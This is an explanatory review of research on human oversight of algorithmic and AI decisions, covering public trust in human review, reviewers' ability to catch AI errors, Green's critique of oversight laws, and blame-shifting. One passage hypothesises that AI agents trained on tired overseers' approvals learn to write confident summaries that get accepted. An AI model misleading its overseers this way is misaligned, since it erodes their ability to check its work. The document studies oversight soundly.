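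These results seem to favour spending money on accuracy and appeals rather than on reviewers. But the participants could take a 99 percent accuracy rate as fact because the researchers had stipulated it. A visa applicant usually cannot check such a figure. Announcing human review may also be much cheaper for an agency than making its algorithm more accurate, so even a 4-point gain could look attractive.

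### Adding a doctor to AI advice

In medical experiments that tested a different comparison, Reis and colleagues showed people identical advice and changed only what they said about its source. One study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and another had 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same four exchanges, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux.

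The researchers told a third of the participants that the advice came from a licensed doctor, another third that it came from an AI-supported chatbot, and the rest that it came from a chatbot and that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented it. The last description was roughly true for all three groups, because the researchers had drafted the answers with ChatGPT and a physician had edited them.

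In the first study, people rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the chatbot group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. People rated the chatbot's advice that a doctor had supposedly revised 0.29 standard deviations below the doctor's own advice. Reis and colleagues found no detectable difference between the ratings for this revised advice and those for the chatbot's advice alone.

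Empathy ratings followed the same pattern, as did the results of the second study. Participants in that study were also less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI had helped produce it, whether or not a doctor had revised it. The studies were likely to detect differences of roughly 0.27 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from the doctor's revisions. But they don't support the idea that a doctor's review makes AI advice as acceptable as a doctor's own.

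Mentioning AI can also lower people's opinion of a human doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a physician. Those who read that the physician used AI for diagnosis rated the physician's trustworthiness 3.62 on average, compared with 3.88 among those who read nothing about AI. They were also less willing to make an appointment (3.16 compared with 3.61). Even the use of AI for administrative work lowered both ratings.

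Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes some scenario studies in which people found doctors with AI just as acceptable and trustworthy as doctors without it, and others in which disclosing the AI made doctors seem less competent, empathetic or trustworthy. In surveys and interviews, many patients say they would accept AI in a supporting role.

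Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what people expected. A patient who expected a doctor may see AI with a doctor's review as a loss, while a patient who expected only a chatbot may see it as an improvement. An insurer that replaces its medical reviewers with software and then promises human oversight is mostly dealing with people who expected a doctor, so the promise would have to make up for what the insurer took away.

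Reis and colleagues suggest that the wording may also matter, contrasting their result with the trust people showed when assured that humans would keep the power to decide. Their own description instead had the chatbot write the advice and the doctor edit it.

### Deciding and checking

Surveys suggest that people distinguish between a human who decides and a human who checks. In three studies for *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), Haesevoets and colleagues asked UK respondents about the roles of AI, politicians, citizens and human experts. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in a decision than any of the human groups. They preferred AI to advise these groups rather than decide by itself, and found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

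Respondents also thought that AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than the humans did, and that it did so more through good results than through a fair process or giving people a say. If people value AI mainly for its results, they have a reason to want it in the process but not to let it make the final decision. Haesevoets and colleagues conclude that the public is sceptical of AI in government but does not want to exclude it entirely.

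*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss survey that asked about the two human roles separately, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The survey questioned 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023, and both samples were weighted to represent the Swiss population. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners. The table shows the average share that chose each answer, leaving out the few who did not know.

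| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

In both years, more people wanted a human to decide with AI's advice than wanted AI to decide with a human check. Between the two years, support for the human check fell by about 4 percentage points, and support for keeping AI out rose by more than 7. The small declines in the other two answers could be due to chance. By 2023, about 40 percent wanted no AI involvement in the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a therapy.

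Many promises of human review describe the arrangement that lost support, in which the system produces a decision and a person checks it. The promise for WISeR, that a clinician makes any recommendation against coverage, is closer to the more popular arrangement, in which a person decides. Organizations therefore have a reason to say a human "decides" even when "checks" would be more accurate.

The share of respondents who found AI decisions "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24 to 30 percent. Baumann and colleagues link these changes to the spread of generative AI, and their data show that Swiss news coverage of AI grew sharply over the same period. But they had no comparison group unaffected by the AI boom, so other events between the two surveys could have contributed. The second survey is also more than three years old, and opinion may have changed again since.

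Preferences also vary with the task. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary on medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper, people generally trusted decisions more when a human assisted than when the system decided automatically, except for investments. That would fit the British finding that people do not want more human influence everywhere. The summary does not give the size of the effect.

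An older study suggests that even a human with no say over the case can be reassuring. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that participants trusted a decision by AI more if people had trained the AI than if automated methods had. When a human made the final decision, the way the AI had been trained did not matter to them. The researchers concluded that it is important to involve a human in either the training or the final decision.

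If the result holds more widely, a company could gain some trust by talking about the experts behind its software, without assigning anyone to review decisions.

### From survey answers to real decisions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading about imaginary systems. Participants who compared two visa procedures on a screen were not waiting for a visa, and those in the Reis studies judged answers to other people's questions and could not ask their own. Someone who has just lost a benefit may care much more about having a human reviewer than a paid survey participant does, or may care only about getting the benefit back.

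People who join online panels may also be more comfortable with computers than the general population, even when researchers match the panel to it by age, gender or region. This could affect the results, because the British participants who preferred apps cared least about human involvement in visa decisions. Participants' attention also varies. The German researchers excluded anyone who averaged less than five seconds per choice, and Horvath and colleagues found similar but less precise results when they kept only the participants who passed their attention checks.

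Few studies observe what people do. Reis and colleagues took a limited measure of this in their second study by letting participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. In the group that read about a chatbot with a doctor's review, 22.9 percent saved it, compared with 19.3 percent for the doctor and 18.5 percent for the chatbot alone. With 410 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Saving a link also shows curiosity more than acceptance. People who said they were less willing to follow AI's advice were apparently still interested in trying the tool.

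The effect of the promise is also hard to separate from the effect of the procedure it describes. The Belgian text promised human involvement and described trained civil servants who evaluate the output before a final decision. The British experiment specified how much of the decision the administrator made. A person who gets a real refusal letter may be told only that a member of staff reviewed the case. They must guess what the review involved, and may imagine that someone considered their individual circumstances. According to In-Mind, people expect humans to do this better than machines.

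Horvath and colleagues recommend studying how different official statements about AI affect citizens. An agency could do this with its own decisions by including a truthful sentence about human review in a random half of its letters, then comparing complaints and appeals between the two groups. Fewer appeals could mean either that people found the decisions more legitimate or that people with good grounds for an appeal assumed someone had already looked properly at their case.

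## What people think the reviewer does

In the In-Mind article that introduced DocBot, Langer, Baum and Laux write that people tend to expect a human involved in a decision to catch errors, consider individual circumstances, show empathy, explain the decision, be open to persuasion and be answerable if something goes wrong. Each expectation requires something different from the reviewer, so the same review can meet some of them and not others.

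People can hold these beliefs without having compared humans with machines. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about which perform better. Similarly, *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed policy submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, found that the submissions stressed the need for human review but that few considered whether it would suit such decisions. Existing review procedures are meant to find human errors and biases, so a supervisor used to checking the work of tired caseworkers may not know what to look for in a statistical model.

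### Catching errors

To catch errors, a reviewer needs to know the subject, look at the evidence independently, and recognize when the machine is wrong. Recognizing errors is hard if the machine is usually right. In a hypothetical example from In-Mind, DocBot diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors 80 percent.

Suppose DocBot sees 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, the doctor would get 80 of those 100 patients right but 180 of the other 900 wrong. A doctor who overruled DocBot at every disagreement would correct 80 of its mistakes but add 180 new ones. To improve on DocBot, the doctor has to know which disagreements to act on. Information that DocBot lacks would help, such as a symptom the patient mentioned only in conversation.

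Research summarized by In-Mind suggests that people have trouble telling accurate AI outputs from inaccurate ones, and that their involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate, although there are promising exceptions. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) report an online experiment in which 66 percent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate a decision fully. Letting participants monitor and adjust the recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate.

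The finding shows that human control can make an algorithm more attractive while making its results worse. It does not show how benefit claimants feel about an official's adjustments, because those participants were using the recommendations themselves.

### Considering circumstances and showing empathy

People generally expect humans to be better than machines at taking account of unusual situations. To do this, a reviewer needs facts that the software did not use and enough discretion to act on them. A reviewer who sees only the fields the software processed is unlikely to discover that a claimant missed an appointment because of a funeral, and even a reviewer who learns of the funeral cannot help if the rules allow no exception.

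For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who rent out homes to holidaymakers. They asked about software that Amsterdam had planned, but not deployed, to help find illegal rentals. Eight interviewees thought civil servants could correct the software's errors, and eight thought civil servants would be willing to understand the nuances of a case. Six thought AI could not consider context or let owners argue their side.

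Fewer interviewees, three of the 21, said that officials should show empathy and politeness. Others spoke of care and commitment, and one wanted to "talk to someone that can understand what I'm afraid of". To meet that wish, a reviewer needs contact with the person. An official who reads a file with sympathy may reach a kinder decision, but a person who gets a standard letter can't tell that the official was sympathetic. This may be one reason why participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues did not find a chatbot's advice more empathetic when they were told a doctor had revised it.

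### Explaining, listening and answering

A patient may assume that a doctor who approves DocBot's diagnosis can explain it. To do that, the doctor must either understand how DocBot reached the diagnosis or examine the patient and form independent reasons for it. Examining the patient works even if nobody can interpret the software, but it takes about as long as an ordinary diagnosis. A doctor who merely confirms the output can only pass on whatever explanation the software supplies.

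Twenty of the 21 landlords whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed judged the decision-maker's integrity partly by the basis for the decision, and wanted a clear statement of which rule they had broken. Software that applies fixed rules could provide that statement without a human reviewer.

To be open to persuasion, a reviewer must be reachable and have time to listen and the authority to change the outcome. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, studied why people generally prefer a human to an algorithm when an algorithm's decision is reviewed. They theorise that people want control over the process because it raises their chances of a favourable outcome, and that people see a human as easier to influence.

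In the online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly, as the theory predicts. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer, because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them. The link with desire for control is a correlation, so some other trait could explain both. But if the theory is right, much of the appeal of human review depends on being able to talk to the reviewer. A patient who can't talk to the clinician confirming a refusal has no more control than with the software.

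Persuasion also conflicts with some other things people want. An official who can be persuaded may treat a shy claimant worse than a good speaker, and one of the landlords acknowledged that owners given a chance to argue might lie. An agency that wants consistent decisions may therefore see openness to persuasion as a defect, even though the people whose cases it decides see it as the main reason to have a human there.

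Finally, people may think that a human reviewer gives them someone to hold accountable. This requires that they can identify who made the decision, and that a court, regulator or employer can demand reasons and impose consequences. The reviewer must also have had real control over the outcome. A reviewer without that control is there to take the blame, as Wagner warned about quasi-automation. An organization can be answerable for its software without any reviewer, so adding a reviewer's name to a decision letter does not by itself give a claimant a better remedy.

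### The comfort of a familiar figure

A human can reassure people without doing any of this. In-Mind compares a purely symbolic human to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays by smartphone, a skeuomorph that makes the new procedure feel familiar. A doctor's name under DocBot's treatment plan could do the same.

Unlike the other things people believe a reviewer provides, familiarity requires no time, information or authority. It may also become a weaker reason for wanting a reviewer. In-Mind predicts that attitudes will change as people get used to AI and as chatbots become more human-like. If so, patients may come to find DocBot familiar enough without a doctor, and organizations would gain less from including a symbolic one.

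### When the human decides

People's ability to tell meaningful review from nominal review depends partly on whether they notice the reviewer's role. After the interviews, Yurrita and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 223 people in the Global North. Participants read about a city that used AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI assessed a reported property and its output determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged suspicious cases, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the warning.

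Participants saw the arrangement with a civil servant as more able, and this difference accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings of ability. They also thought it had more goodwill and integrity. They rated the process as 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, a large effect compared with most of the acceptance results described earlier.

In the experiment, ratings of ability and integrity each predicted perceived fairness, but goodwill did not once the researchers controlled for the other two. In separate analyses, either ability or integrity alone could statistically account for the civil servant's whole effect on perceived fairness. People may therefore call human involvement fair mainly because they expect a competent and principled decision, and less because they expect kindness. Even with the civil servant, the average goodwill rating was slightly negative, at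 −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone.

This explanation is less certain than the effect because Yurrita and colleagues randomly assigned the civil servant but not the beliefs about ability and integrity. Someone who simply liked the procedure may have given it high marks on every question.

Two earlier experiments, one of them by Yurrita and other colleagues, found no significant difference between full automation and AI supervised by a human, who checked either every decision or only those in which the AI had low confidence. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their later study had a different result partly because a civil servant made the decision and the AI only advised. Swiss survey respondents likewise preferred a human who decides with AI's advice to one who checks AI's decisions.

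If that explanation is right, people do respond to how much authority the human has. But the experiments also differed in subject and in how they measured attitudes. Yurrita and colleagues included neither a supervising human for comparison nor a civil servant who approved everything the AI flagged, so their experiment cannot show how participants would have rated token review.

### When the human only sometimes looks

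Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) ran a closer test in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, recruiting 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a decision procedure in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. In the policing example, a senior officer had to decide whether to order body searches of everyone in a small area of the city.

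The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the procedure. In two of them, a computer assessed the facts and an official had the final say. One version stated that the decision would "never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the official would analyse every case in depth. The other stated that the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone" and that the official would analyse only some cases. Participants then rated the procedure from 1 to 7.

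| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer assesses, and a human always analyses the case and decides | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| Human decides without a computer | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| Computer assesses, and a human decides but only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.0 |
| Computer decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.8 |

Participants noticed how much work the human did. Their fairness ratings were 0.20 points higher when a human occasionally analysed cases than when no human was involved, and another 0.36 points higher when the human always did. Occasional analysis therefore produced a little over a third of the total gain. The 0.20-point difference is also less certain, because it was statistically significant when the researchers combined all three subjects but not for policing or refugee placement alone. They calculated that with groups of this size they could reliably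 detect differences of about 0.27 points or more.

Participants thought thorough human review was fairer than a human working alone, partly because they thought it was more accurate. This fits the belief that two assessments catch more errors than one. Perceived accuracy did not explain why they disliked full automation, so they apparently also wanted something else from a human, but the experiment did not establish what.

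Participants rated thin review about as fair as a procedure with no computer at all, and all four ratings were above the middle of the scale. An agency that replaced its officials' judgment with software and occasional checks might lose little perceived fairness, even if it was honest about the change.

The thin review in this experiment involved some real oversight, because the official could overrule the computer and sometimes studied a case. A reviewer with no time to study any case might have scored closer to full automation. More importantly, the researchers told participants how rarely the official studied a case, but an agency is unlikely to write in its letters that decisions are usually based on the algorithm alone.

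### A small study at a kiosk

Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, came closer to a real encounter by having 43 participants use a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and to complete a social-housing task, in which much more was at stake. In this "Wizard of Oz" study, researchers simulated a system that appeared to work by itself. Each participant experienced one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI with human supervision, or a human advised by AI.

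The quantitative analysis found no significant effects. In interviews, however, participants valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They asked for a conversation before the decision so that they could describe their circumstances. They also wanted one afterwards to make it easier to appeal.

The lack of significant effects is weak evidence that the arrangements make no difference. The study had 43 people in three groups, or about 14 in each. A comparison between two groups of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation, far more than most studies of this kind find. If the true difference were roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, like the one between constant and occasional analysis in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the comparison would detect it only about one time in ten.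 Yurrita and colleagues planned for at least 205 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, partly because they were testing seven hypotheses and had set a stricter threshold for significance.

Participants could sincerely want meaningful oversight and still be unable to tell from a kiosk's screen whether a decision has it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of their preferences than of their ability to detect such oversight.

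### What this means for staffing

Suppose a health insurer refuses 10,000 claims a month. Spending 20 minutes on each would take clinicians about 3,300 hours, while spending ten seconds on each would take about 28. Either way, the insurer can write "A licensed clinician reviewed your claim" in every letter. If patients judge the process by that sentence, longer reviews don't increase their trust, though the insurer may still want longer reviews to avoid mistakes, lawsuits or a regulator's attention.

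If people responded to the reviewer's time, authority and contact with them, a bare promise of review would persuade fewer of them, and the insurer would have to offer more. Evidence on how people respond to descriptions of review leans towards this view. People rate a procedure as fairer when they read that a human analyses every case than when they read that one does so occasionally, and they seem to respond more to a human who decides than to one who supervises. But a detailed description does not always work. In the Belgian government text, a promise of thorough evaluation by trained civil servants hardly changed trust.

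People respond to how review is described, but that doesn't mean they can tell whether the description is true. In the experiments by Yurrita and colleagues and by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, participants read a text, and no real official reviewed anything. They gave higher ratings when the text described thorough review, and would have done so even if the description had been false. An agency that provides thin review can expect a rating near the 4.84 in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's table if it admits this, and near the 5.20 if it calls the review thorough, at least until someone finds out. The public's preference for meaningful review therefore rewards agencies more directly for improving the description than for improving the review.

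Without access to the organization's records, people can check their contact with the reviewer more easily than any other part of the review. A patient who calls about a refused operation can notice whether the clinician has read the surgeon's notes, can say which coverage rule was decisive and is willing to reconsider. A pleasant call proves little, because an insurer could staff the phone line with friendly employees who have no power to change anything. The patient learns more if the clinician cannot answer basic questions about the case, but still only about that one refusal.

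## How oversight requirements can legitimize flawed algorithms

People can rarely tell how carefully anyone reviewed a decision about them, so they depend on lawmakers to require proper review. Green argues that these requirements can make matters worse, because people cannot reliably do the oversight required of them, yet policymakers and the public treat the requirements as protection anyway. If both claims are true, officials examine algorithms less closely than they should, and the harms continue. When a harm comes to light, front-line staff take the blame instead of the agency leaders who chose the system and the vendors who built it.

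### What 41 policies ask for

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. He sorted them by their main requirement.

| Central demand | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
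| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably improve decisions |

The counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles, and deliberately included material on two controversial kinds of tool. All ten documents about those tools fall in the discretion group.

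Twelve of the policies on solely automated decisions let people request human review of the outcome. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to request it.

Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green doubts that this is enough. Judges can already disagree with risk scores. Explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

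### How well people oversee algorithms

Green cites evidence that some reviewers trust algorithms too much and others override them badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools, but mainly to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Urging reviewers to override more often might have helped in London, but it could have made the judges' decisions worse.

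Agencies usually adopt algorithms because the software predicts better than their staff, which makes it difficult for the same staff to catch its mistakes when agencies ask them to.

Research published since Green's article lets us measure the problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

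The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many oversight policies require.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that shows both patterns, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each task.

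| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. If so, human oversight works best where people already outperform the algorithm, which is also where an agency has the least reason to buy it. A government that adopts software because it outperforms caseworkers should expect a result closer to the one for fake hotel reviews, where people using an algorithm to detect fakes were less accurate than the algorithm alone.

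An update on generative AI found the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some errors may remain.

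These averages support Green only in part. Adding a person to a good algorithm often makes decisions less accurate, but people usually decide better with AI than without it. Results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks were not government decisions. It is also hard to tell from an average whether a reviewer would notice if a normally reliable system broke down.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers said that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally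 zero.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. The recordings had not become harder, since the participants who first classified each sound without advice did about equally well throughout. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was always wrong, participants had to override it to be correct. They therefore rejected 58 percent of its wrong recommendations and accepted 42 percent. Participants caught some of the failing system's errors, but they would have been more accurate without its advice.

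Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some took the disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique known as cognitive forcing. It did not help here, although Green had described it as promising. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent of those who saw the AI's advice first.

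The experiment was small and its malfunction was extreme. Real systems seldom go from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different sound, which may have confused participants. But hospital doctors face fatigue, time pressure and competing work, which could make a malfunction harder to notice.

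Specialists can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists err in practice.

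Oversight may become harder still as people supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's actions all day gets tired of checking them. Over months, they also get less practice at the underlying work and become worse at spotting mistakes. Developers may then train the agent on these approvals, which could teach it to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

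Mitchell and colleagues base this on decades of automation research, newer studies of AI use and users' own reports. They did not run an experiment, and the training loop is a hypothesis. They suggest having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which is close to the technique that failed in the heart-sound experiment. They recommend combining this with other remedies, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

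The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on when the review happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. It recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems and intervene well, instead of checking only that the software has an approval button.

### When staff did catch the errors

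The best-known evidence against Green's first premise comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the county's screening tool to miscalculate some scores, for example by reading parts of a family's record as zero. Nobody could ethically have introduced such errors on purpose when screening real reports of child neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to compare the score that staff saw with the score they should have seen.

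Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30 percent of the others. Their judgment seems to have been sound, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports in that range and for only 15 percent of the others.

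Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked for "mandatory" investigation, compared with 34 percent of all reports marked that way. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked reports, although some may have deserved it for other reasons. Staff showed no clear sign of spotting overestimates in the lower score ranges.

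The "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have produced from correct data. The results show that staff could compensate for faulty inputs, but not that they could correct a bias in the model itself. Most of the displayed scores were also equal to or close to the correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff succeeded partly because of their working conditions. The staff had heard the caller's account, and they had the access and time to look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and staff hired later might rely on it more.

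In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call the evidence on oversight mixed and set out four conditions for oversight to work. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could reject any recommendation but had little information beyond the recording and a misleading figure for the AI's accuracy, whereas Allegheny's staff had both power and independent information.

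Green's first premise is therefore too strong if it means that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. He cites the Allegheny result himself and claims only that the great majority of the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The newer evidence better fits a narrower premise, that people oversee algorithms unreliably unless someone has arranged the conditions they need. Many of the policies he surveyed do not require anyone to arrange those conditions.

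### Treating the requirement as protection

Green supports his second premise mainly with statements by lawmakers, courts, agencies and vendors. The European Commission, for instance, called human oversight and other measures in its proposed AI Act "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. His most detailed example is a court case.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether judges could consider COMPAS's predictions of rearrest when sentencing. The court was concerned that such tools could be inaccurate or biased and that using them could violate a defendant's right to due process. It relied on judges' discretion to address both concerns. A judge could use a score to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and every score had to come with a list of criticisms of the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning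 that the trial court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may inform only sentences a judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it. If it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and then the court's concerns about accuracy and due process apply again. He concludes that a court unwilling to allow COMPAS without human oversight had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

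The court's position is more coherent than Green allows. A score can be one factor among several, changing the outcome in close cases without determining any sentence by itself. The court could therefore find that the score made no difference to Loomis's sentence without implying that scores never do. But the ruling does little to help a defendant whose sentence did change, because it assumes that judges can tell how much weight they gave the score. Green cites experiments in which risk scores made people give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, and argues that people often do this without noticing.

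The required warning may not help much either. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin court's solution in an experiment and found that warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had limited effects (cited in Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023).

In *Loomis*, judges accepted human discretion as an answer to doubts about an algorithm, but the case doesn't reveal whether they would otherwise have banned COMPAS, demanded better evidence or allowed it anyway. To show that oversight requirements reduce scrutiny, researchers would need to compare similar proposals with and without a promise of review. For example, they could ask legislators to assess the same algorithm and randomly vary whether its description mentions a human reviewer.

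Some of Green's evidence counts against the claim that oversight requirements legitimize flawed algorithms. He notes that policy documents citing research on human oversight usually express reservations about such oversight, so at least some officials know its limits. Despite promises of oversight, several US cities and states have banned police facial recognition, and 62 civil society organizations asked the EU to prohibit some uses of AI outright.

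The evidence that promises of human review give the public a false sense of security is even weaker. They can hardly have that effect on the whole public if they often fail to reassure people. Assurances of human involvement have raised trust in some experiments and barely changed it in others, and British participants did not become much more forgiving of inaccurate systems when humans had a larger role. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust and public-sector AI and concluded that the EU's prospects of engineering citizens' trust were uncertain.

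Green's argument can hold even if human oversight doesn't reassure the public, though. Many of the laws he surveyed permit an algorithm if a human is involved, so an agency that meets this condition can use a flawed algorithm legally. His second premise, that oversight requirements legitimize flawed algorithms, is well supported in this legal sense. The claim that the requirements also lead officials and citizens to see the algorithms as legitimate is plausible but largely untested.

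### Who takes the blame

Green's claim about blame applies even to competent reviewers, because they too can draw attention away from the people who decided to use the system.

His main example is the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of the match, which was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the police for investigating improperly. The city's police chief agreed, telling *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". By then, the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

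The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches, so protection against false matches depended almost entirely on them. Police leaders had chosen the technology despite local opposition and evidence that facial recognition was less accurate on Black faces. According to the department's data, officers used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. Green therefore holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers who handled the case.

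He accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, and he doesn't want to exempt front-line staff from all responsibility. The officers had the power to prevent the arrest. How much blame they deserve depends on whether the department should have been using the system and could reasonably expect them to catch its errors. The case is good evidence that leaders and vendors shift blame, but it does not show that Detroit adopted the technology because of a promise of human review.

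Green connects this pattern to the "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case in aviation. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing initially blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had also misled the US aviation regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately.

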